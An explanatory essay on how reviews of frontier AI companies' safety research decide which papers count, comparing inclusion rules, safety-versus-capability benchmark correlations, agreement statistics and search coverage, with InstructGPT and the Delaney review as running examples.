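# Deciding what counts as safety research when classifying frontier lab papers

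## Why counts of safety papers disagree

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the other companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models publish part of their research, including some on keeping AI systems from doing harm. Since 2024 several groups of researchers have counted these safety papers, sorted them by topic and drawn conclusions about what the companies neglect. Their counts differ widely. One review found 80 papers from three companies, and another found 383 from five over an overlapping period. The extra companies and the longer period explain some of the difference. The rest comes from decisions about what to count, which are hard because many papers could reasonably be included or left out.

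*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is one of them. It describes how a team at OpenAI turned GPT-3, then the company's main language model, into InstructGPT. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. To teach it to follow instructions, the team used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method that trains a model towards outputs that people prefer. First, contractors wrote examples of good answers and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. Then the contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. Finally, the team trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. The contractors preferred the answers of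 an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

There is a good case for calling the InstructGPT project safety research. OpenAI's Alignment team, which worked on making AI systems act as people intend, ran the project. On tasks where the answer should stick to a supplied text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained invented information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when a prompt asked for respectful language, though it did not improve significantly on tests of social bias. OpenAI's announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), gives the aim as making the models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned".

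There is also a good case for calling the InstructGPT paper product development. Most of the training prompts came from OpenAI's customers, and nearly half of those asked the model to write something, such as a story. OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model in its API for developers. It suggested that the training "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompting alone. It also warned that a model that follows instructions better may be easier to misuse. A reviewer who goes by the team's stated purpose will count the paper as safety research, while one who goes by the most visible result may well leave it out, even if both have read it correctly.

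### Safety, capabilities and the work in between

Reviewers differ on which research counts as reducing harm from AI systems, so their counts of safety papers differ too. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, defines safety research as research on making AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real-world conditions. It counts 11,829 English-language articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at a US organisation. A paper on keeping an X-ray classifier accurate after a hospital buys a new scanner would easily fit ETO's definition. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) includes only work that bears on large-scale misuse or accidents, so it would probably exclude the X-ray paper. A claim that a company published twenty safety papers therefore means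 little without the definition used to count them.

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more, or to do it better or more efficiently. For example, a new training method might reach the same test scores with half the computing power. In these reviews, dual-use work is research that plausibly advances both safety and capabilities. (Elsewhere the phrase usually refers to civil and military uses.) Mechanistic interpretability is an example. Researchers in this field try to translate the numbers inside a model into concepts a person can understand. Success might help researchers detect a model that deceives its users, but Delaney and colleagues point out that it might also make more useful models easier to design. They see no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research in general.

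Several other kinds of work are close to that boundary. Robustness is how well a system keeps working on unusual inputs or under deliberate attack. In an example from Delaney and colleagues, a driverless car that has learned to stop at red octagons may drive past a stop sign of another shape. A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, such as copying itself onto a new server, or tends to behave harmfully. Reasoning faithfulness is how far the steps a model writes before answering reflect what produced the answer. If a model takes its answer from a hint in the question but writes out a derivation that never mentions the hint, the written reasoning is unfaithful. A company might study any of these to prevent harm or because customers pay for products they can rely on, and the motive is often unclear from a paper's title and abstract.

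### What the reviews are for

Delaney and colleagues wrote mainly for people who fund research. A government or philanthropist who ignores what companies are already doing may pay to duplicate it, and may miss the chance to back different approaches in case the companies' own approaches fail. Such a funder wants to find useful work that companies will not do unprompted, so Delaney and colleagues also looked at commercial incentives, since a topic with few papers today may attract a company once it helps to sell a product. They add that their review cannot identify good funding opportunities by itself, because a funder still has to judge whether a line of research is likely to succeed, whether it could do harm, and which institution should carry it out.

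The other reviewers had different readers or concerns in mind. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, wanted to know whether companies study what happens after a product's release, and used their counts to argue that outside researchers need access to data from AI systems in use. Finke (2026), in the blog post *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, wanted to know what share of each company's output is about safety, and thinks that share should be very high. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, looked at conferences instead of companies. They asked whose harms the word "safety" covers, and in particular whether safety researchers study harm to Black communities.

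| Review | Companies or venues | Period | Papers counted | Word for the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI | January 2022 to July 2024 | 80 | "safe AI development" |
| Strauss and colleagues | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI; six US universities | January 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 of 9,439, of which 383 from companies | "safety and reliability" |
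| Finke | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | 2016 to 2025 (OpenAI), 2021 to 2025 (Anthropic), from 2023 (DeepMind) | 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers, before sorting | "safety", against "capabilities" and "other" |
| Silva and Oduro | Ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics | 2020 to 2025 | 2,182 of 69,290 | "AI safety" |

Few of these numbers measure the same thing. Finke's include everything the author collected, whether or not it was about safety, and Silva and Oduro's include papers by anyone who got into the ten conferences. The most comparable numbers are the 80 papers of Delaney and colleagues and the 383 company papers of Strauss and colleagues. These work out to about 2.6 and 6.1 papers a month, so the longer period covered by Strauss and colleagues explains only part of the difference. Meta and Microsoft must account for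 some of the rest. We can't tell from the totals how much is due to different definitions of safety, because the reviewers also searched in different places.

Two versions of a study can also use different names for the same set of papers. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the 2025 study, reports the same 1,178 papers from the same 9,439, but they are labelled "AI risk and reliability" papers in its abstract. Someone who reads only that abstract might not realise that this is the earlier count of safety papers.

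### From an inclusion rule to a reported gap

A reviewer who wants to identify what a company neglects must make a series of decisions, each of which limits what the reviewer can learn from later ones. The InstructGPT paper is a convenient example to follow through these decisions.

1. The reviewer writes an inclusion rule, the test a paper must pass to count as safety research. Delaney and colleagues, for example, count work on making a model forget biology that would help someone build a weapon, but leave out work on making it forget a private person's data, which they think has less to do with large-scale risks. Whether InstructGPT passes depends on whether the rule asks about purpose, method or effect.

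2. The reviewer collects papers. The full set is the corpus, and it helps to say whether one means the set before or after applying the rule: for Strauss and colleagues the corpus shrinks from 9,439 papers to 1,178. InstructGPT can turn up twice at this point, because OpenAI announced it in a post in January 2022 and the paper followed in March. Someone who collects both posts and papers has to notice that they are the same work.

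3. The reviewer credits each paper to a company. One way is to go by the first author, which gives InstructGPT to OpenAI. Another is fractional counting, in which each institution receives a share of the paper equal to its share of the authors, so that a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four adds 0.5 to OpenAI's count. InstructGPT has twenty authors, and by the time it appeared one had moved to Anthropic and one to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation. If the reviewer goes by their new employers, OpenAI gets 0.9 of the paper and Anthropic 0.05. Both did the work while at OpenAI, so a full point for OpenAI seems fairer, but software that reads affiliations may not pick up a footnote.

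4. The reviewer settles the disputed cases, meaning the papers on which the rule gives no clear answer. RLHF papers such as InstructGPT belong here, along with much work on robustness, evaluations and reasoning faithfulness. It is better to decide for a whole kind of paper at once and write the decision down, since a reviewer who decides paper by paper can easily treat two similar papers differently.

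5. The reviewer sorts the included papers with a category scheme, a list of research areas. Delaney and colleagues use eleven areas, and their description of "enhancing human feedback" fits InstructGPT well. But the paper also reports fewer invented facts, which would give it some claim to their area "honest AI", and they allow each paper only one area.

6. The reviewer decides how much each paper weighs. In the simplest scheme every paper counts as one, whether it took twenty people a year or two people a month. Citations are an alternative weight, and would favour a paper as well known as InstructGPT.

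7. The reviewer adds up the areas and reports a gap where the total is low. The distribution of a company's counted papers over the areas is its portfolio. A company with 30 counted papers on interpretability and 10 on robustness has a portfolio of three quarters interpretability and one quarter robustness.

Early decisions about which papers to count can change the percentages for unrelated areas. Suppose a company has 40 counted papers, 4 of them on robustness, which makes robustness 10% of its portfolio. If the reviewer then admits 10 RLHF papers, robustness drops to 8%, although the company has done no less work on it. Anyone comparing two reviews by percentages has to check for this first, which is much easier when the reviews also give the number of papers.

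An area with few or no counted papers is best described as an apparent gap, because the count may have missed relevant work. Delaney and colleagues counted no papers from any of the three companies on multi-agent safety, the study of risks that arise when AI systems interact. But they knew of relevant work at DeepMind, including Melting Pot, a set of tests for tendencies such as cooperation among several AI agents, and they noted that DeepMind has a whole team for game theory and multi-agent research. The count missed papers of this kind for reasons such as a first author outside DeepMind or a title without the search terms. Delaney and colleagues still expected companies to have weak incentives to work on multi-agent safety, so the area may be neglected, but the zero is poor evidence of that. A funder who relied on it could end up paying for research that DeepMind already does.

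Companies also do not publish all their safety research, so even a perfect search would miss some of it. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons for holding work back. A result that makes models both safer and more capable could help a competitor or a foreign government. A detailed account of a defence could help people trying to get past it. Sometimes researchers do not want to write a paper. These reasons apply more strongly to some areas than to others. Interpretability results are relatively harmless to publish, while some work on resisting attacks is safer kept private, so a company could divide its researchers equally between the two and still publish far more on interpretability. Delaney and colleagues analyse incentives partly to correct for this, asking what a company would have reason to study whether or not it published the results. That is sensible, but it yields only an expectation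 about unpublished work. The seven steps apply only to published papers, so anyone who wants to measure all the research done would need other evidence, such as staff numbers or computing budgets.

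## Writing the inclusion rule

A reviewer can decide whether a paper is safety research by its topic, its authors' motives, the effects of its results, or the publishing company's label for it. Most reviewers mix these criteria, sometimes without saying so. Keeping them separate helps because they lead to different errors and give different classifications even for ordinary papers.

Papers on adversarial examples are a good test of an inclusion rule, because whether they count as safety research depends heavily on how the rule is written. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model get it wrong, such as a photograph changed so slightly that a person sees no difference but an image classifier names the wrong object. Researchers have written a great many papers on such attacks and on defences against them.

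### Topic

Roytburg and Miller (2025) used a topic rule in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* to measure how often people who work on AI safety write papers with people who work on AI ethics, which covers topics such as discrimination and accountability. They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields. They then searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, had a language model judge whether each paper with at least one match belonged, and kept 6,442. They also used the keywords to sort papers by field. A paper with three safety matches and one ethics match would score 3/4 for safety, and any score strictly between 0 and 1 counted as mixed. This gave 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones.

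Anyone can read a keyword list, object to an entry and run the search again without it. The reviewer doesn't have to guess anyone's motives, and the same list applies to every company. The definitions in Delaney et al. and Strauss et al. are also based largely on subject matter, though they cover very different topics.

One weakness of keyword matching is that words have several meanings. As Silva and Oduro point out, "alignment" can refer to lining up two images, and "bias" can be a statistical property with no social meaning. A language model that reads the abstract will catch many of these cases, which is presumably why Roytburg and Miller added one.

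A harder problem is that one topic can contain both work that reduces harm and work that doesn't. A list that includes "adversarial robustness" lets in every adversarial-example paper, even those on classifiers that could hardly hurt anyone. Silva and Oduro add scope rules to address this. They count adversarial robustness as safety research when the system is a language model or an agent, and as "reliability" when it is a narrow vision model. They also count attacks that extract training data from language models as safety research, but methods for training on private data as ethics. These distinctions are sensible, but each depends on a judgement about which harms matter, so a topic rule is less neutral than its list of keywords suggests.

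### Motive

In 2019 and 2020 Jess Riedel and Angelica Deibel compiled a bibliography of research on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. They wanted to help donors assess the organisations doing this research. *RAFT* (Alex, Lifland and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the bibliography's inclusion rule and uses the bibliography for one of its eleven tasks, which test how well language models classify text.

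Under this rule, a paper must be directly motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI (TAI) turn out well, and it must contribute substantively to meeting it. It doesn't have to mention TAI, since some authors leave the subject out for the sake of appearances. Riedel and Deibel exclude a paper if it "would likely have been written even in the absence of TAI-safety concerns". They also require that a paper have some content on safety, not just capabilities, that it be written for researchers, and that it meet a low standard of quality, but they don't require peer review. The rule generally excludes articles on driverless cars and includes articles on the foundations of decision theory for very general AI.

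Most adversarial-example papers fail this test because Riedel and Deibel think they were written out of an interest in capabilities and near-term safety. They intended the rule partly to keep such papers out, and wrote that far too many papers were "merely relevant to safety". The rule suits the donors for whom they compiled the list.

Readers can't see motives, and Riedel and Deibel admit that judging them is "inherently subjective". RAFT gives some idea of how much this matters. Alex and colleagues gave crowdworkers the full rule and 50 labelled examples, collected five labels for each of 100 papers, and took the most common answer. These answers had an F1 score of 0.609, averaged over the two possible labels, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines how many of the right papers a rater finds with how many of the rater's picks are right. Giving every paper the more common label scored 0.344, and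 GPT-3 scored 0.656. The crowdworkers averaged 0.735 over all eleven tasks, so this was one of the harder ones for them.

Those crowdworkers were not specialists, and the score measures agreement with Riedel and Deibel's labels. Two people who know the field might agree much more. But a policy analyst classifying a few hundred company papers may be closer in expertise to the crowdworkers than to Riedel and Deibel.

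Company papers are also hard to classify because a company can have several motives at once. InstructGPT came from OpenAI's Alignment team, which fits the first half of the rule reasonably well, but OpenAI would probably have built something similar for its customers without any concern about transformative AI. If so, the rule excludes the paper.

### Effect

A reviewer can judge whether the work improves the safety of AI systems more than their general capabilities, regardless of the motives behind it. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed this test in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* for researchers planning their own work, but it is easy to adapt into an inclusion rule.

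Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that greater capability has mixed effects on safety, since a more capable model may make fewer mistakes but may also do more damage if someone misuses it. Suppose a researcher wants to improve on model A's score on a safety test. Model B scores higher on that test and the same on general tasks, while model C scores higher on both. Model B is clearly an advance in safety, but it is hard to tell whether model C is, because its higher safety score may have come from making the model better at everything. They call this general improvement a capabilities externality.

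Hendrycks and Mazeika ask researchers to measure how a method affects both safety and general capability. The safety metric might be how well a model detects unusual inputs, and the capability metric might be accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. A method qualifies if it improves the balance between safety and capability, and more cautious researchers can look for methods that leave general capability roughly unchanged. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that this is possible for detecting unusual inputs. More accurate image classifiers tend to detect them better, but some methods improve detection without substantially improving accuracy.

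Some researchers object that they can't study long-term safety problems without more capable models. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that plenty of neglected safety problems don't require them, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. Others argue that a well-intentioned company has to build powerful AI before its competitors do. Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that anyone can reliably keep such a lead, and think the resources may do more good in safety research. A reviewer who adopts the effect rule sides with them, at least for the purposes of the count.

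In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks, turned the idea into a three-step statistical procedure for benchmarks, which are standard tests with a score. "Safetywashing" is their term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

1. They compute a capability score for each model. They took 26 chat models and their results on twelve general benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. The results form a matrix B with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and they rescale every column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Principal component analysis then finds the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differ most, PC₁. The capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This single number captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results.

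2. They run the same models on a safety benchmark, reversing the scores where necessary so that higher always means safer. Then they compute the Spearman correlation between the safety scores and the capability scores. This compares the order of the models on the two measures. It is 100% if the order is the same and −100% if it is exactly reversed.

3. They interpret the result. The general benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so a safety benchmark with a correlation of that size is hardly distinct from a capability benchmark, and a developer can expect to raise the score just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues call anything below 40% low. A negative correlation means that more capable models do worse.

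By this standard, about half of the safety benchmarks examined were closely tied to capability. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, so the numbers are best treated as historical.

| Benchmark | What a high score rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answering questions about long texts, used in research on supervising very capable models | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
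| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Conversation that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to get round a model's refusals | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge that would help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

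Adversarial-example papers fall on both sides of the inclusion rule. ImageNet-A is a collection of natural photographs that classifiers find difficult, and scores on it had a 97.9% correlation with ordinary accuracy. For resistance to projected gradient descent, an attack that calculates small harmful changes to an image, the correlation was −41.8%. In a list of topics, both would probably come under robustness. Ren and colleagues conclude from cases like this that verbal arguments about which areas are "really" safety are a poor guide, and that people should measure the correlations instead.

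Judging a benchmark is different from judging a paper, though, as calibration shows. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, where lower is better. If c is the model's confidence and p is the share of answers it gets right at that confidence, the score is the average of (p − c)², which is the calibration error, plus the average of p(1 − p). A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a 95.5% correlation between Brier score and accuracy, but only a 20.1% correlation between accuracy and root-mean-square calibration error, which leaves out the p(1 −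 p) part.

When a researcher tries several calibration methods on one model, however, the Brier score may isolate calibration quite well. So a paper can make a real safety advance on a benchmark that fails the procedure, as long as its authors held the model fixed. Ren and colleagues consider the convention of holding the model fixed too weak, because later researchers tend to ignore it. That is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but less of a reason to exclude a particular paper, since a reviewer can check whether its authors followed the convention.

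*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the correlations themselves need careful handling. It examines four safety benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, in which a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. Over 20 models, the F1 score on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. But the share of harmless records that a model correctly cleared had a correlation of only 0.16, so whether the benchmark passes depends on the metric. That second correlation had been 0.85 on the first nine models they tried. Even the 26 models that Ren and colleagues used are a small sample. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 0.40 on 26 models has a 95% interval from about 0.02 to 0.68, and the interval is wider if several models come from the same family.

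*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 56 benchmarks run on 53 models. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind, which broadly supports the original worry that safety benchmarks may measure capability. The bias result goes further than the 2024 study, in which the three main bias benchmarks had low correlations with capability. But the scoring method also mattered a great deal. Benchmarks on which a language model grades free-form answers resembled one another more than benchmarks on the same subject did. A safety benchmark might therefore look distinct from capability benchmarks partly because it uses a different kind of grader.

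The meaning of a strong negative correlation is also open to dispute. The WMDP correlation is nearly as strong as the one for QuALITY, but negative, because WMDP tests for knowledge that is safer for a model to lack. Ren and colleagues accept this, since nobody can improve the score by scaling a model up. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) illustrates the general point with the example that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2 because it could help to design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. Desai and colleagues want to know what a benchmark measures, so they disregard the sign when they test whether a benchmark has the right label. A reviewer who uses the effect rule should probably follow Ren and colleagues, because the aim is to find work that ordinary progress would not deliver.

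The effect rule uses the most relevant criterion of the three so far but is the hardest to apply. Many papers don't report both measurements. Ren and colleagues left out some areas, including transparency, for lack of established benchmarks, and nobody can run the procedure on a paper about regulation. The rule seems most useful for checking doubtful cases after an easier rule has classified most of the papers.

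### The company's own label

The easiest rule to apply is to count whatever a company presents as safety research. It takes no judgement, other people can reproduce the classification, and the company knows better than an outsider why it did the work.

It also lets the company decide which of its own papers count as safety research. Ren and colleagues describe what they call "safety by association", in which people treat a paper as safety research because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. They say the same work might pass as ordinary capabilities research if it had a different framing and different authors. They add that companies have public-relations reasons to present capability gains as safety progress, especially under pressure from regulators.

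One of their examples involves Google DeepMind and BBQ, a set of questions about social situations that invite stereotyped answers. For the ambiguous questions, the correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The disambiguated questions supply the missing facts, and BBQ includes them as a comparison. Scores on the disambiguated questions correlated with capability at 76.8%, yet DeepMind reported them as a safety metric. Desai and colleagues later found that overall accuracy on BBQ tracks reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracks other bias benchmarks, and that it is often the only bias result in recent commercial releases.

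Labels also make comparisons between companies unreliable. A company with a "safety" page on its website will get a high count, while one that files the same work under "research" may get none. Labels are more useful for finding papers than for judging whether they count as safety research. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, searched the websites of 35 safety labs and individual researchers because much safety work never goes through peer review, then applied separate inclusion criteria to what they found.

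### A narrow definition and its critics

Whichever kind of rule a reviewer picks, they must also decide how much harm, and what sort, it should cover. Silva and Oduro are unusually open about this choice. They had a language model sort the papers, and they call the definitions they gave it their "main design decision". They defined safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction. The definition comes from the field's own research agendas and from company safety frameworks, the documents in which AI developers state which risks would make them act. Papers on harm from discrimination go into a separate ethics class.

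They chose the narrow definition so that they could criticise it. They note that most company frameworks have no threshold for discriminatory harm, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's do cover it. If the companies' definition determines which risks lead to action, it makes sense to ask what research looks like under that definition and whose harms it leaves out.

Silva and Oduro's finding that little work on social bias falls under safety may be circular, because their definition puts most of that work in the ethics class. They acknowledge this and add three measures that they consider independent of the labels: how often safety papers mention race, what vocabulary abstracts use for racial harm, and where the papers on race appear. The first is not really independent, since the definition decides which papers are safety papers. The vocabulary is better evidence. Of 254 papers with a focus on race,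 only 3 described the harm in safety terms.

Their narrow definition also covers more than its wording suggests. Under one of their scope rules, interpretability counts as safety research whenever it gives general insight into how models work, even if the work uses a toy model. Interpretability makes up 761 of their 2,182 safety papers, or 35%. Someone comparing two reviews should read the scope rules as closely as the definitions.

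### Testing whether others would apply the rule the same way

Silva and Oduro applied their definition in two stages. In the first, a DeepSeek language model read the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers and put each into one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning. It classed borderline papers as safety or ethics, so that a later check could remove them. This produced 3,172 safety candidates and 5,202 ethics candidates. In the second stage, another DeepSeek model rated how central safety or ethics was to each candidate: 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal on a par with others, 3 for the main goal. Removing the papers rated 1 cut the safety set by nearly a third, to 2,182.

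To see how reliable the judgement was, they gave the same instructions to a model from a different family, Google's Gemma 4, for a sample of 454 papers. Weighted to represent all the candidates, the two models agreed on 85% of papers about whether to keep or drop them. That sounds good, but two raters who both keep most papers will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

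Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that one would expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Silva and Oduro report a kappa of 0.46, which people usually describe as moderate. Rearranging the formula gives the chance agreement:

pₑ = (pₒ − κ) / (1 − κ) = (0.85 − 0.46) / (1 − 0.46) ≈ 0.72

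Chance alone would have produced agreement on about 72% of the papers. The models exceeded that by 13 percentage points, which is 46% of the 28 points possible above chance.

The same figures show roughly how the models differed. The DeepSeek model kept 77% of the candidates. For chance agreement to reach 0.72, Gemma must have kept about 91%, because 0.77 × 0.91 + 0.23 × 0.09 ≈ 0.72. Most of the disagreement was therefore over papers that DeepSeek dropped and Gemma would have kept. If that difference held across all 8,374 candidates, Gemma would have kept roughly 1,200 more safety and ethics papers than DeepSeek, using the same definition and instructions.

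Kappa can be low even when raters seldom disagree if one label is much more common than the other. Silva and Oduro therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which has the same form but estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of papers that the two raters keep. Their raters kept 77% and 91% of the papers, so π is 0.84, chance agreement is about 0.27, and AC1 is 0.79, as they report. Both statistics use the same 85% raw agreement and differ only in how they estimate chance agreement, so it's best to give both along with the raw figure.

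Silva and Oduro also checked by hand the 34 sampled papers on which the models disagreed about centrality. One of them read the titles and abstracts and agreed with DeepSeek on 29. This is fairly strong evidence that DeepSeek applied the rule as the two intended, but weaker evidence that an outsider would apply it the same way. The check also can't reveal papers that both models got wrong. Silva and Oduro call centrality their weakest label. The first stage was much more consistent, with 98% agreement and a kappa of 0.89 on which papers to keep as candidates. Judging centrality seems harder than recognising a subject, much as the crowdworkers in RAFT found with motive.

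### How much the breadth of the definition matters

Silva and Oduro also compared their classes with those of Roytburg and Miller, whose idea of safety includes robustness, uncertainty and verification. They matched 4,317 papers that appear in both studies. The studies mostly agree on ethics, with 81% of Roytburg and Miller's ethics papers also in Silva and Oduro's ethics class. Of the 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller call safety, only 27% fall into Silva and Oduro's safety class, even before the centrality check. Silva and Oduro class another 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics.

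Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer a broad definition can add the reliability class to the safety class. That would raise the overlap to 58%, but it would still leave out the third of the papers classified as general machine learning. Many of those papers use safety vocabulary in another sense. In "conservative" reinforcement learning, for example, the caution is about a method's own estimates. So even a reader who has both sets of labels can't convert one count into the other just by adding classes.

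*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) gives the fullest argument for a broad definition. They propose that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems, whatever the harm. This is a motive rule like Riedel and Deibel's, so a motive rule can be either broad or narrow. They reject the view that safety concerns only catastrophes from future systems, and the view that it is a branch of safety engineering, which would exclude theoretical arguments about advanced AI and proposals for licensing it. They think a good definition should explain what the recognised kinds of safety research have in common and help to reduce harm. The boundaries of a field influence which projects get priority and which experts policymakers listen to, so leaving out people who study bias or privacy can make their work a lower priority and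 reduce their influence on policy.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that this definition is not too broad, because it excludes work on whether those who use AI have legitimate power, work on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and work on using AI to help people flourish. None of these is mainly about preventing harm.

Evidence from Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh points in a similar direction, though they recommend working on shared problems and do not call for a single field. They compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences. Researchers in both fields worry about opaque systems, results that others can't reproduce, and weak governance. Yet when a language model scored how far each paper engaged with the other field and combined that field's ideas with its own, it classified 95.4% of the papers as not engaging. An inclusion rule that follows the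 boundary between the two communities will therefore miss relevant AI ethics research.

The case for a narrow definition is mostly practical. Riedel and Deibel needed one because a bibliography of everything relevant to safety would have been of little use to donors. Silva and Oduro put reliability in its own class to keep general reliability improvements from counting as safety research. Under a broad rule, a company can build a large safety portfolio by making its product more dependable for paying customers, without addressing the dangers that may worry a funder most.

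A fairly narrow definition of safety research seems the better starting point for a review of what frontier companies neglect, as long as the reviewer publishes a list of the excluded papers with the reason for each exclusion, so that someone else can put them back. But a narrow definition limits what the reviewer can report. If the rule excludes papers on discrimination, the reviewer will count zero of them whether or not the company has studied the subject, so the zero can't be used as evidence of neglect.

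## Collecting papers and crediting them to a company

Two reviewers who agree on an inclusion rule can still report different gaps if their searches find different papers. Any search finds some kinds of paper more easily than others. If researchers in an area rarely put the usual safety words in their titles, or if a company announces its work on a website the reviewer doesn't know about, the reviewer may count almost no papers in that area because the search missed them.

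### How Delaney and colleagues searched

Delaney and colleagues describe their search in enough detail for readers to see where this happened. Their review, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, covers "safe AI development", by which they mean building systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. That is broader than alignment, which they take to mean making a system act as its developer intends. But it covers only how systems are built, so it leaves out research on correcting a system after release, making models harder to steal, and using AI to strengthen other defences, such as those against cyberattacks.

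To be included, a paper had to date from January 2022 to July 2024, be relevant to safe AI development, and have a strong association with Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. The reviewers judged relevance from the title and abstract, and read further when they were unsure. They credited a paper to a company if the company had published it on its website or if the first author listed the company as an affiliation.

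The reviewers went through the posts on the three companies' websites by hand and followed the links to research. They also ran a program over arXiv, the server where machine learning researchers post papers, often before peer review. The program collected papers with a safety-related term in the title and a first author at one of the companies, and the reviewers checked the results by hand.

A paper could therefore enter the dataset through a website or through arXiv, but on arXiv it needed both the right title and the right first author. Take a company's papers in one area. Let w be the share that its website links to, k the share with a search term in the title, and f the share with a first author at the company. If these are independent of one another, the share of papers found is

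w + (1 − w) × k × f

Suppose a hypothetical company has written 20 papers in each of two areas. Its website links to 10% of them, and its own staff are first authors on 75%. A reviewer collects the linked papers, then searches for the rest by title and keeps those with a staff first author. The reviewer finds about 13 of the 20 papers in an area where 80% of titles contain a search term, but only about 5 in an area where 20% do. If the website linked to 90% of the papers, the reviewer would find about 19 and 18. The same search can therefore work well for one company and badly for another, and it works worst for areas without a standard safety vocabulary.

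### What the search missed

In September 2024 Delaney and colleagues corrected their review because an error in their code had hidden some relevant papers. The total rose from 61 to 80, so the original dataset lacked almost a quarter of the papers the method should have found. Ten of the 19 added papers were about enhancing human feedback. The number of papers on unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model, rose from zero to two.

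The correction did not change the main advice in the review by Delaney and colleagues. Both versions list the same three areas as likely to progress slowly without outside support: multi-agent safety, safety by design, and model organisms of misalignment, which are simple models built to show a dangerous behaviour. But anyone who cited the original version as evidence that companies published nothing on unlearning would have been wrong. The institute's web summary of the review has also carried the old total of 61, so it helps to specify the version when citing it.

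Correcting the code did not fix the limits of the search itself. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *IAPS*, shared the review on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Arthur Conmy, who worked on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, looked through the data there and estimated that it missed about half of his company's papers in that field. He named three:

- McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they disabled one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated.
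- Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, worked on a tool that breaks down a model's internal activity into a small number of features that a person may be able to interpret. Their version needed half as many active features for comparable accuracy.
- Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, improved on that design.

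All three papers are plainly about interpretability, but none has the word in its title. Searching abstracts would have helped find the two on sparse autoencoders, whose abstracts mention interpretable features. It might not have helped find *The Hydra Effect*, whose abstract contains no form of the word "interpret".

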